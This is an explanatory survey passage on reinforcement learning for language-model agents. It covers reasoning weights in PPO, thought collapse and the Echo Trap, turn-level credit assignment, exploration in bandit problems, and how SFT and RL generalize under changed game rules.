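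A program searches the text for that keyword and passes the symbol to the game, which extends the formula and returns a reward and a new image. If the program finds no usable action, it picks a legal one at random. This keeps training going but makes the learning signal noisier, because unreadable text can then be rewarded by luck. After 512 or 1,024 steps, depending on the task, PPO updates the model using advantages from a small critic network on top of the language model.

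### Why the reasoning needs a smaller weight

PPO has to know how probable the chosen action was before and after an update. The true probability of "+" is a sum over every chain of thought that could have ended in "+", which nobody can compute. The obvious substitute is the probability of the text the model actually wrote. But the reasoning is much longer than the action, so its tokens swamp the total. Zhai and colleagues scale the reasoning down by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

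$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o) \leftarrow \lambda \log \pi_\theta(\text{reasoning} \mid o) + \log \pi_\theta(\text{action text} \mid o, \text{reasoning}).$$

In ALFWorld, the log-probability averaged about −20.3 for the reasoning and −0.4 for the action. The plain sum is −20.7, or about one in a billion, even though a log-probability of −0.4 means that the model would choose this action two times in three once it had written the reasoning. With $\lambda = 0.3$ the total becomes $0.3 \times (-20.3) - 0.4 = -6.5$. (The actual ALFWorld runs used 0.2, which gives −4.5, and the card games used 0.5.)

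Even with the weight, the reasoning makes up 94% of the −6.5, so the action still contributes little to the total. The weight's effect is clearer in PPO's ratio of new to old probability. Suppose an update raises the log-probability of the reasoning by 1 and leaves the action's unchanged. Without the weight, the ratio is $e^1 = 2.7$, so a slight change of wording would push it far past a clipping limit of 1.2. With a weight of 0.3 the ratio is 1.35, and with 0.2 it is 1.22. The weight also scales the gradient that reaches the reasoning tokens, so with a weight of zero the reward would not directly train the reasoning.

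Zhai and colleagues compared several weights on their simplest task. Training worked between 0.3 and 0.5 but failed at 0.1 and below and at 0.7 and above. They reported that weights from 0.2 to 0.5 worked best across their experiments.

### Five tasks and their scores

In NumberLine, the model moves a number between 0 and 5 to a target by adding or subtracting 1. Points24 is a harder version of EZPoints, with four cards and a target of 24. In both formula games, the model earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 1 for a wrong formula or an illegal symbol. In Blackjack, it decides whether to take another card. The fifth task is ALFWorld, the simulated home from the egg task, with camera images added to the text. The model earns 50 points for finishing a household task and 1 for reaching a subgoal, and loses 1 for a command that isn't on the allowed list.

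| Success rate, % | After SFT | After SFT and RL | SFT and RL without reasoning | GPT-4V | Gemini | Small network with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumberLine | 24.8 | 89.4 | 26.9 | 65.5 | 82.5 | 87.1 |
| EZPoints | 23.0 | 50.0 | 29.9 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Points24 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blackjack | 23.1 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 25.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 |
| ALFWorld | 17.7 | 21.7 | 16.3 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 0 |

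RL produced large gains on three of the five tasks. On two of those, NumberLine and Blackjack, a small network trained on features from the same kind of image encoder did nearly as well, so the language model's knowledge mattered most in EZPoints. The ALFWorld average includes both gains and losses. Success at cooling an object and putting it away rose from 0 to 18.8%, while success at finding and placing two objects fell from 28.6% to 18.0%. All the RL figures are peaks of training curves, so they slightly overstate its performance.

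Removing the chain of thought lowered performance by 21 points on average in the card games and by 5 in ALFWorld, but did not lower it in Blackjack. The models without chain of thought had also gone through SFT without it, so the comparison reflects its removal from both stages of training.

The gain from RL also depends on the starting model. *GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the recipe and got almost the same final scores, 90.5% on NumberLine and 48.0% on EZPoints. But its SFT models started at 59.5% and 39.0%, so the gain from RL on EZPoints shrank from 27 points to 9. The fine-tuned models also lost their lead over commercial models, since GPT-4o, prompted without fine-tuning, scored 100% and 79% on the same two games.

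Zhai and colleagues tested each model only on the task it had trained on, so their results give little evidence of how the models behave in new environments. They did not move a trained model from one game to another or change the rules between training and test. A rule change would have been easy to test, because their Points24 software can count jacks, queens and kings as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10. They also did not separate familiar rooms from unfamiliar ones in ALFWorld.

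### Reasoning that stops following the image

Points24 was the only game in which RL achieved nothing. Wei and colleagues examined the model's output there and found that, as training went on, it wrote the same thought for different cards, that it should append "10" to the formula, and then appended it whether or not a 10 was on the table. They call this thought collapse. It also occurred in a 13-billion-parameter model and in runs twice as long. In ALFWorld, they removed the text descriptions so that the model had to rely on the images. RL then peaked at 4% success, below the 6% of the SFT model it started from.

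They think this happens because the reward depends only on the action, which leaves the much longer reasoning unsupervised. Their remedy, GTR, has GPT-4o check and rewrite the model's reasoning at every step. The model learns the corrected reasoning by SFT and the actions by PPO, and the corrections accumulate in a single dataset, as in DAgger. On Points24, GTR reached 17.5%, compared with 2.5% for RL alone, 11.0% for imitating the corrections alone and 13.5% for GPT-4o with access to a program that searches for formulas.

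The combination therefore did better than its teacher, but it needed a capable one. Without the formula program, the corrections were poor and the score did not improve. Gradually withdrawing the corrections led back towards collapse. When a model gave the reasoning a numerical grade instead of rewriting it, the total reward rose somewhat but the success rate did not.

### The Echo Trap

Text-only agents have similar problems. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on Sokoban, Frozen Lake (a grid of slippery ice with holes) and a choice between two slot-machine arms. Scores typically rose and then collapsed. A larger, three-billion-parameter model kept improving on WebShop, a simulated online shop where it started from a high score.

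The collapse often came with repetitive reasoning, a pattern called the Echo Trap. In one task, the model chose between two arms, Phoenix and Dragon. Phoenix always gave a reward of 0.15, while Dragon gave a reward of 1 a quarter of the time. Before training, the model wrote varied guesses about what the two names might imply. After 150 rounds of training, it wrote nearly identical sentences choosing Dragon, without giving a reason. Dragon has the higher average reward, so the training reward did not discourage this repetition.

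In Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task dropped sharply at step 40, an early warning before the average reward collapsed at step 90. The size of the gradient jumped at about the same time, and runs seldom recovered after such a jump. In Sokoban there was no early warning, because the spread and the average fell together near step 10.

A small spread in rewards is a particular problem for GRPO because it divides by that spread. Each move in this version of Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1. Suppose four attempts all fail, three with a reward of −1.0 and one with −1.1 because it took one extra move. The advantages are 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the fourth, so GRPO penalizes the extra move as strongly as it would penalize one failure alongside three successes.

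Wang and colleagues therefore trained only on the quarter of starting positions with the largest spread. They also dropped the KL penalty and raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets successful behaviour grow faster. In Frozen Lake with PPO, filtering alone delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140 when they kept 75% of the starting positions, and prevented it for the whole run when they kept 50%.

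Stable training did not guarantee good performance. The stabilised method solved 20.3% of Sokoban puzzles and 21.8% of Frozen Lake tasks, while SFT on solutions from a search program reached 74.6% and 23.0%. In a separate comparison of training settings, the best Sokoban agent solved 33.6% of ordinary puzzles and 31.6% of those with unfamiliar map symbols, but only 6.6% of larger puzzles with two boxes.

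### Varied reasoning that ignores the task

Many trainers watch for collapse by tracking entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is. Entropy can miss the problem. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, split the variety of the reasoning $Z$ into two parts, where $X$ is the input:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

The first term, the mutual information, is how much the reasoning depends on the input. The second is the variety among answers to one input, which entropy monitoring usually measures. A model can keep the second term high by rewording one generic plan in many ways while the first falls towards zero. To detect this, the researchers calculate which prompt in the batch makes a given piece of reasoning most probable. If the reasoning is generic, the prompt that produced it ranks first no more often than it would by chance.

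They trace the failure to tasks on which all attempts earn about the same reward. The model learns little from these tasks about what works, but the KL penalty and the bonus for varied output still push its reasoning towards something generic. Dropping these tasks from each update raised Qwen2.5-3B's peak score with PPO from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on Frozen Lake. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model of the same size, success on an image-based version of Frozen Lake rose from 19.5% to 79.0%. With GRPO, however, filtering lowered the Frozen Lake score by 3 points.

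The evidence for filtering is stronger than the evidence for the new measure. Mutual information correlated only modestly with success across runs (0.39), though this was better than entropy, whose correlations were slightly negative. When the researchers kept every Sokoban task but trained only on the best and worst attempts at each, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% even though their measure of input dependence fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

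Other work has found collapses with different causes. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started to confuse the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a tool call, so its calls failed even though it still had the underlying ability. That model became stable when it was given SFT on tool use before RL, but Qwen3-1.7B still collapsed occasionally. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model being trained to predict an environment's responses collapsed rapidly when one trajectory was cut into many overlapping examples. Using a single turn from each trajectory fixed this. When variety keeps falling and reward has stopped rising, the method in *Long-MDR* (2026) returns to an earlier checkpoint and resumes training with a stronger push for variety. *T²PO* (2026) also shows strong existing methods becoming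 unstable under some random seeds.

### Which turn earned the reward

Both *RAGEN* studies deal with rewards that barely differ between attempts. A related problem arises within a single attempt, when one final reward has to cover many turns. A critic can divide it up. If $V(h_t)$ is the reward the critic expects after history $h_t$, a simple estimate of the advantage of turn $t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t).$$

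Suppose that in the egg task, with $\gamma = 1$, the critic estimates the chance of success at 0.6 both before and after the pointless trip to the fridge. The trip then gets an advantage of 0. If picking up the egg raises the estimate to 0.8, that turn gets an advantage of 0.2, long before the final reward arrives. These advantages are only as reliable as the critic's estimates. Wang and colleagues suggest that PPO was less stable than GRPO on Frozen Lake because slippery ice makes the value of a position hard to estimate.

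The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes several ways to assign credit to individual turns. Turn-PPO treats each response as one action. SWEET-RL trains a critic with information that the agent lacks. Unlike the expert who sees the tiger, this critic demonstrates no actions, so it does not by itself teach the agent to skip the search. TARL uses a language model to judge each turn. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) compares steps taken from similar situations in different attempts, which extends GiGPO's comparison of identical states. *VETTA* (2026) estimates one value for each response and another for each token. It centres the token values within each response, so they shift credit between tokens while the turn's advantage sets the overall level.

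More frequent rewards can also lower performance. In *C3* (2026), PPO with rewards for the process as well as the outcome reached 69.0% on WebShop and then fell to 11.2% late in training. The agent's final block of reasoning repeated itself until it hit the length limit, although the agent searched about as often as before and made no more of the invalid moves that the extra rewards targeted. A version that corrected the credit assignment fell only from 66.2% to 60.8% over the same period.

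### The whole score for every step

The simplest approach to the credit problem is to ignore it and give every step of an episode the same advantage, as GRPO does. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025) did this in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct eight times on each of two games, Snake and Frozen Lake without slipping. In Snake, an apple earns 1 point, and a collision loses 3 and ends the game. They then tested each trained model on four versions of the games.

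| Trained on | Tested on | Mean reward before | After | Change (standard deviation over runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | Snake | −2.61 | −1.49 | +1.12 (1.00) |
| Snake | Snake with poisoned apples | −3.30 | −3.51 | −0.21 (0.83) |
| Snake | Frozen Lake | −0.21 | 0.05 | +0.26 (0.20) |
| Snake | Slippery Frozen Lake | 0.02 | 0.13 | +0.11 (0.11) |
| Frozen Lake | Frozen Lake | −0.16 | 0.57 | +0.73 (0.20) |
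| Frozen Lake | Slippery Frozen Lake | 0.04 | 0.23 | +0.19 (0.06) |
| Frozen Lake | Snake | −2.70 | −2.67 | +0.03 (0.14) |
| Frozen Lake | Snake with poisoned apples | −3.30 | −3.31 | −0.01 (0.05) |

On Frozen Lake, the trained model beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is 24 times its size and scored 0.38 without training on the game. On Snake, the best of the eight runs reached 0.45, but the average stayed at −1.49. A conventional network trained only on Snake scored 4.58. Dilkes and colleagues suspect that too little exploration and the crude division of credit explain the poor Snake results.

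Transfer was just as uneven. Training on Snake improved the model's score on Frozen Lake, but the reverse was not true. Part of the Frozen Lake gain may have come from better-formed commands rather than better navigation. The game itself never gives a negative reward, so the starting score of −0.21 must come from the half-point penalty for each invalid action.

In the poisoned version of Snake, the prompt includes a warning that eating an apple loses a point. The average change on this version is well within the noise, but the best Snake player did considerably worse than the untrained model. It had learned to seek apples and kept doing so despite the warning.

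## Exploration in bandit problems and tic-tac-toe

Dilkes and colleagues suspected that their Snake players explored too little, but Snake also tests navigation and planning, so a low score could have other causes. A multi-armed bandit problem isolates exploration. The agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and each arm gives a random reward with a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. The choice between Phoenix and Dragon was a bandit with two arms. The agent's choices don't change the arms, so the only difficulty is deciding when to try another arm and when to stay with the best one found so far.

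### Regret and the upper-confidence-bound rule

The usual measure of failure is regret, the expected reward lost by not choosing the best arm every time:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}\right],$$

where $\mu_a$ is the average reward of arm $a$ and $\mu^*$ that of the best arm. An agent that spends 50 steps on an arm worth 0.6 when another is worth 1 has a regret of 20. If it never switches, its regret keeps growing in proportion to time. A good algorithm's regret grows more and more slowly.

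The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule is one such algorithm. At step $t$ it selects the arm with the largest value of

$$\bar{x}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar{x}_a$ is the arm's mean reward so far and $n_a$ the number of times the agent has tried it. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose that at step 10 the agent has tried arm A nine times and arm B once:

| Arm | Tries | Mean reward | Bonus | Total |
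|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 1.22 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 2.15 | 2.45 |

A greedy agent picks A because its mean is higher. The UCB rule picks B because a single try is poor evidence of an arm's true mean. If B kept averaging 0.3, the rule would select it five times in a row before going back to A. An untried arm has an infinite bonus, so the rule begins by trying every arm once. The $\ln t$ term slowly raises the bonus of arms that aren't being chosen, so the rule eventually tries them again. Many versions multiply the square root by a different constant, and a smaller constant makes the rule greedier.

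### Three failures before training

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's open Gemma 2 models at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The bandit arms were coloured buttons, the prompt listed earlier choices and rewards, and each run lasted 50 steps.

The most common failure was greediness. With ten buttons, the 2B model tried 40% of them on average, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. Coverage stopped rising after about ten steps, even when the researchers extended the runs to 100. With 20 buttons, the largest models tried only 45%. Without a chain of thought, models of every size tried only about a quarter of the ten buttons. Labelling the buttons with numbers instead of colours raised the 27B model's coverage to almost 90% of ten buttons, although the problem was mathematically the same.

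The second failure was frequency bias, a tendency to repeat whatever action appears most often in the prompt. Schmied and colleagues took short histories of random choices, repeated the last action up to 100 times and recorded which action the model favoured next. The 2B model favoured the repeated action 96% of the time, even when the history contained a better one. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time, but it was very greedy.

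Schmied and colleagues called the third failure the knowing-doing gap. They told the 27B model to write out the UCB rule, calculate each button's value and act on the result. They counted the reasoning as correct if the highest value belonged to the right button. They give the share of correct reasoning as 87% in the main text and 89% in an appendix, while their full breakdown adds up to 90%. The model reasoned correctly but took the greedy action in 58% of all steps, or 64% of the steps with correct reasoning. It reasoned correctly and took the optimal action in only 22% of all steps. Their 2025 preprint also gives the 87% and 64% figures.

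This gap overlaps heavily with greediness. An action counted as greedy if it had the highest UCB value among the buttons already tried, and as optimal if it had the highest value of all. The two can differ only while some button is untried, so the 58% measures how often the model failed to press a new button despite reasoning that counted as correct. The one example in the paper also suggests that "knowing" is a generous label. The model correctly gives the untried buttons an infinite value, then writes that green, at 1.47, has the highest value, and picks green. Its action matches its stated conclusion, so the mistake is in the reasoning.

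### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models on a pool of 512 bandits, using PPO's clipped objective and a KL penalty, and tested them on new bandits of the same kind. They updated all the parameters because low-rank adapters had not improved the larger models' decisions enough.

With ten buttons, the 2B model's coverage fell at first, but after 30,000 updates it was 12 points higher than at the start. The model still left about half the buttons untried. Its frequency bias also weakened. When an action had been repeated at most ten times, the model favoured it 35% of the time, down from 70%, but the bias remained strong after many repetitions. Schmied and colleagues also report a narrower knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap only in the 27B model before training.

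Regret clearly fell for the 2B model, but the evidence for the 9B model conflicts. The researchers report in the main text that RL lowered its regret, yet they note in an appendix that the untrained model did better in the same comparison. They suggest that the trained model explored more and that 50 steps were too few for the extra exploration to lower its regret. The same problem affects their test with 20 buttons, where UCB has to spend 20 of its 50 steps trying each button once and ends up with more regret than the larger language models. Low regret in such a short test may therefore reflect too little exploration rather than skill.

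Forcing the agent to press every button once before choosing freely helped most, lowering regret at every model size. The models could evidently choose fairly well once they had the information, and their main weakness was collecting it. Adding 1 to the reward for each new button during RL raised the 2B model's coverage from 50% to 70% and reduced regret. Replacing one action in ten with a random one helped only slightly. Raising the reasoning limit from 256 to 512 tokens per step brought the trained 2B model to the level of the trained 9B model.

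Fine-tuning on expert data worked better than RL on rewards alone. After SFT on 32,000 runs of the UCB rule, the 2B model had about as little regret as the rule, whether or not the demonstrations included written calculations. The UCB rule has no more information about the arms than the learner does, so its runs include exploration that an expert who could see the hidden state, such as the tiger's location, would skip.

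In tic-tac-toe, unlike in a bandit problem, each move changes the next position. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. RL raised the 2B model's average score against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, its score rose from −0.95 to 0, the best possible score against perfect play. These results depended on listing the legal moves in the prompt. Without the list, the trained model averaged 0.45 instead of 0.75 against the random opponent.

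### Longer runs, more arms and different rewards

Schmied and colleagues did not change the number of arms or the reward distribution after training, leaving that to future work. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both changes in *When Greedy Wins*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandit problems with five arms and 50 steps, then ran them for 300 steps. They trained some models on Gaussian rewards, which vary continuously and can be negative, and others on rewards of 0 or 1.

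They compared SFT on worked UCB calculations with three kinds of RL. One used the arms' own rewards. Another replaced each noisy reward with a score based on the chosen arm's true average. The third gave a reward of 1 whenever the model chose the arm UCB would have chosen. The table shows results for the 7B models trained and tested on Gaussian rewards. Its last column gives the share of runs in which the agent never chose the best arm again after step 50.

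| Agent | Best arm chosen, over 300 steps | Best arm abandoned by step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 71.7% | 25.0% |
| UCB | 80.6% | 3.1% |
| Model before training | 63.1% | 0% |
| RL on the arms' rewards | 79.8% | 1.6% |
| RL on true averages | 81.1% | 3.1% |
| RL for matching UCB | 85.7% | 7.8% |
| SFT on UCB | 81.3% | 6.2% |

The model trained to match UCB chose the best arm more often than UCB did, but it also gave up on the best arm more often, in 7.8% of runs compared with 3.1%. With 64 runs per agent, that is five runs against two, so the exact ranking means little. The model's reasoning is better evidence of a change in strategy. In 98% of cases it mentioned a formula whose bonus was $C\sqrt{\ln(n_a+1)/n_a}$, with the arm's own count in place of the total number of steps. With $C = 1$, an arm tried once keeps a bonus of 0.83 however many steps pass, so one unlucky reward can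 rule out the best arm permanently. The standard bonus, $C\sqrt{\ln t/n_a}$, would rise for the same arm from 1.52 at step 10 to 2.39 at step 300.

Chen and colleagues trace this to the reward. Late in a run, UCB nearly always selects the arm with the highest mean, so a model rewarded for matching UCB earns most of its reward by being greedy. Early in training, the model did use the correct formula, but it often miscalculated the square roots and logarithms, so the formula did not reliably earn a reward.

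The learned strategies carried over to some changes and not to others:

| Change after training | Result for the 7B models |
|---|---|
| 300 steps instead of 50 | Regret comparable to that of standard algorithms |
| Ten arms instead of five | Stable performance, while the untrained model settled early on poor arms |
| From Gaussian to 0-or-1 rewards | Mostly successful, with more bad runs after RL on rewards |
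| From 0-or-1 to Gaussian rewards | SFT failed, while RL for matching UCB remained robust |
| More noise, with the arms' averages as close as before | Poor results, because the models explored too little |

In the successful 300-step runs, the prompt gave only the number of tries and mean reward for each arm, so it was hardly longer than in runs one-sixth the length. This made the test easier than it would be for an agent that must read its whole history.

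SFT models trained on rewards of 0 and 1 failed because they had never practised the calculation with negative numbers. In one Gaussian environment, the model made arithmetic mistakes and then, in 78% of cases, chose an arm other than the one it had valued highest. Lowering all the average rewards by 1 increased this rate to 89%, and raising them by 1 reduced it to 44%. The UCB rule works the same way with negative rewards, so the model had learned the procedure only for the kind of numbers in its demonstrations. SFT models trained on Gaussian rewards, which include negative numbers, did not have this problem.

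Model size also mattered. The 3B model chose the best arm 33% of the time before training, 49% after RL on the arms' rewards, 71% after RL that rewarded matching UCB, and 81% after SFT.

In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) found partial transfer to problems with more arms in a larger model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They fine-tuned it on UCB runs from easy problems with five arms, then tested it on hard ones with 20. They scored each agent by the share of its comparisons with other agents in which it earned significantly more reward. The fine-tuned model scored 48.4%, compared with 43.0% for the model with examples in its prompt and 34.0% for the model with neither. Across all the bandit tasks, their best fine-tuned Flash model scored 65.6% and UCB scored 90.6%.

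A model can also learn from its own best runs. Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, repeatedly sampled runs, kept those with the lowest regret and used them for SFT. They trained on bandits with three arms, 25 steps and Gaussian rewards, then tested on Gamma-distributed rewards, with 50 steps for Gemma-2-9B and 100 for Qwen3-8B. In these tests the model read the full dialogue. The estimated exponent of regret growth, where 1 means that regret grows in proportion to time, fell from 0.76 to 0.68 for Gemma and from 0.69 to 0.59 for Qwen. UCB's exponents were 0.61 and 0.58, respectively.

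The improvement in final regret is less certain, since the difference between trained and untrained models was not statistically significant in either case ($p = 0.28$). Gemma's worst run had a regret of 195 before training and 172 after, compared with 41 for UCB. Qwen's worst run improved from 228 to 187, compared with 55 for UCB. Park and colleagues therefore have better evidence that training slows the growth of regret on new rewards than that it prevents very bad runs.

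### Newer models and rewards for exploring

Newer models still show similar weaknesses in some tests. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose one of two peers to do a task in each of 50 rounds. In most runs, the agent settled almost exclusively on one peer after a few rounds, and in many runs that peer was the worse one. The UCB rule usually settled on the better peer while still occasionally trying the other.

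*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) separates the value a model loses by failing to measure the best option from the value it loses by picking the wrong one among those it measured, when measurements are noisy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, lost 1.04 through poor exploration and 0.02 through poor selection. The losses were 0.93 and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, and 0.70 and 0.38 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer models explored more but chose less accurately among the options they measured, so all three fell short of the best option by about the same amount. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and the prompt did not mention measurement error, so these results probably understate what the models can do.

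Strong models can explore well in other settings. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed agents in three environments for up to 100 steps without giving them a task. Claude Opus 4.5 reached an average exploration coverage of 89.5%, and exploring first raised its later task success by 8.6 points. Qwen3-4B covered 28.5%, and only 18.8% after GRPO training on tasks. This drop could also matter when an agent's tools change. Schmied and colleagues found the opposite effect with the 2B model, so RL does not reliably increase exploration.

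One way to change the incentive is to count rewards over several attempts at the same task, so that an agent can use what it learned from a failed first attempt to earn reward in the next. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains agents this way and has them write reflections between attempts, so they can adapt without further parameter updates. Compared with ordinary RL, performance improved by 11% on Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on WebShop, and the agents also did better on harder and unseen tasks.

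## Card games and street navigation with changed rules

In the bandit experiments, models trained to copy UCB calculations on rewards of 0 and 1 failed when rewards became negative, while models trained by RL to match UCB coped. Chu, Zhai and colleagues had already made a general claim from such contrasts in January 2025, and the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became a slogan. Others have since reproduced the main result but disagree about its cause.

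### One rule in training, another in the test

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open vision-language model from Meta, on a card game and a navigation task. The card game, GeneralPoints, is a version of Points24 in which the model writes the whole equation at once. A checking program reports whether the equation is right, and the model gets up to five tries. The prompt includes the values of the face cards. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 makes 24 under the old rule, and (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 makes 24 under the new one.

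The navigation task uses V-IRL, a simulator built from street images of real cities. The model receives a list of directions and at each step goes forward, turns or stops. In training it names its turns by compass direction, such as "northeast", but in the test it must choose among "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". The first direction in the prompt that Chu and colleagues print is to "turn left to face east", which contains the right answer under both rules.

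Each task has a text version and an image version. Chu and colleagues first gave the model some SFT on the training rule. From that starting point they continued with either more SFT or PPO, using the same amount of computation for both. These are the scores under the new rules:

| Task | Measure | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | Games solved | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
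| Card game, images | Games solved | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | Steps correct | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | Steps correct | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The contrast is very large in text navigation and modest in the card games, where RL added about three points. The 1.3% figure is probably so low because a run ends after two wrong tries at the same step, and the routes that Chu and colleagues print all begin with a turn. A model that kept answering "east" would fail at that turn and never reach the straight stretches, which it should still manage because "forward" means the same under both rules.

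The navigation scores also count single steps, so they are higher than scores for whole routes would be. If steps were independent, a model with 91.8% per-step accuracy would complete a little over 40% of ten-step routes, compared with 12% for the starting model. In the image version, neither the RL model nor the SFT model completed more than 1% of routes under the new rule, so the rise in per-step accuracy from 35.7% to 45.0% made almost no practical difference.

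RL's gain in the text card game grew with the number of tries the model had, from 0.5 points with one try to 2.2 with three, 3.0 with five and 6.0 with ten. RL had let the model practise revising wrong answers, while the main SFT data contained only correct first answers.

### New colours and new cities

Chu and colleagues also kept the rules fixed and changed what the model saw. RL on black cards raised success on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while more SFT on black cards lowered it to 13.7%. They also trained models on routes in New York and tested them on 18 routes in nine cities around the world. RL raised success from 16.7% (3 routes) to 77.8% (14 routes), well above the previous best of 44.0%. SFT lowered it to 11.1% (2 routes), a loss of only one route.

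In the card game, RL also made the model better at reading the cards, while SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the outcome-based reward. However, their reward for the image version included a 1.5-point penalty for misreading the cards, so RL trained card reading directly.

SFT did not learn the image version well. Chu and colleagues tried ten more combinations of learning rates and trainable parts, and none scored above 30%, even under the training rule. They suspect that SFT fits the many tokens of the calculation and neglects the few that name the cards. The red-card test therefore compares a method that had learned the game with one that mostly had not.

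### Where RL starts and where SFT stops

RL started from an SFT model because RL alone failed. Without SFT, the Llama model answered the card prompt with long, rambling text from which the checking program could not extract an equation, so the model received no useful reward and did not improve. A better base model might not need SFT first, and Chu and colleagues note that DeepSeek had managed without it.

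Too much SFT is also a problem. Chu and colleagues trained a navigation model with SFT for so long that it got under 1% of steps right with the new directions. RL from that point could not restore its ability to use them.

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, traced what happens between these extremes. They repeated both of Chu and colleagues' tasks with the same Llama model and with Qwen2.5-7B, testing the models at many points during training. In the card game, the Llama model had learned the output format by checkpoint 50. Its score with the new face values rose until about checkpoint 140 and then fell, even though its score under the training rule kept rising. RL recovered some of the loss if it began between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, when the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of training problems and PPO had both successes and failures to learn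 from. But RL generally did not raise the score above its early SFT peak.

Stopping at that peak is impractical because nothing measured under the training rule shows where it is. The peak also affects how to read Chu and colleagues' comparison, which gave SFT and RL the same total computation. By their formula, RL on the card game uses two thirds of its computation to generate attempts, so SFT trained on three times as many tokens (2.7 times in navigation) and had much more time to pass its peak.

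A survey of later work, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), describes the benefit of SFT before RL as conditional. It cites evidence that SFT can impair later RL and that early SFT checkpoints are better starting points for RL than late ones.

### The fake environment

Chu and colleagues blamed SFT itself rather than their data, because performance under the new rule still fell when they repeated SFT on the text card game with imperfect attempts that included errors and messages from the checking program. These demonstrations were more varied, but the face cards still had only one set of values.

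In September 2025, Lin and colleagues argued that varying the rule in the prompt was what mattered. If the rule never changes, a model can reach the lowest possible training loss without using it. They called this the frozen-prompt hypothesis and tested it on Sokoban and the card game with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

A model could score zero under new rules because it ignores them or because training has damaged its ability to solve the puzzle. To find out which, Lin and colleagues built a "fake environment", which shows the new instructions but scores answers by the old rules. In the Sokoban version, the prompt defines 1 as up, but the environment accepts only "Up".

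| What the model does | Real new rules | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the puzzle and follows the prompt | Succeeds | Fails |
| Solves the puzzle but answers in the old words | Fails | Succeeds |
| Cannot solve the puzzle | Fails | Fails |

A model can therefore only do well in the fake environment by solving the puzzle and ignoring the instructions. After SFT on moves without reasoning, Qwen solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, 0% with renamed moves, and 93% in the fake environment. Llama's figures were 92%, 0% and 90%. In the card game, Llama solved 71% under the training rule, 0% when all face cards counted as 5, and 68% in the fake environment.

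Qwen's results in the card game do not fit this explanation. Its success rate fell from 61% to 23% when face cards counted as 5, but it scored only 1% in the fake environment. So it had not simply kept using the old values, and something else must explain most of the drop.

### What varied prompts and written reasoning repaired

If an unchanging prompt is the problem, varying it during training should help. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues replaced the four move names with random words and defined each word in the prompt. For the card game, they used several sets of values for the three face cards, such as 8 for all of them, or 7, 8 and 9. They also tried adding a chain of thought to the demonstrations, first on its own and then together with the varied prompts. They used the ordinary SFT loss throughout.

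These are Qwen's success rates on Sokoban. "Harder puzzles" have two boxes on a 10 × 10 grid.

| Training | Ordinary puzzles | Moves named 1 to 4 | Moves named \*, &, 1 and M | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 84% | 9% |
| SFT, reasoning | 100% | 80% | 22% | 28% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 98% | 100% | 40% |
| RL | 90% | 69% | 55% | 10% |

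Varied prompts almost eliminated the failures on new move names but did not help with harder puzzles. Reasoning helped with harder puzzles and, less reliably, with new names. Varied prompts also reduced success in the fake environment to zero, as expected when a model starts to follow the instructions.

The card game separates the two repairs more sharply:

| Training | Face cards count as 10 | As 5 | As 11, 12 and 13 | Some cards from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
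|---|---|---|---|---|---|
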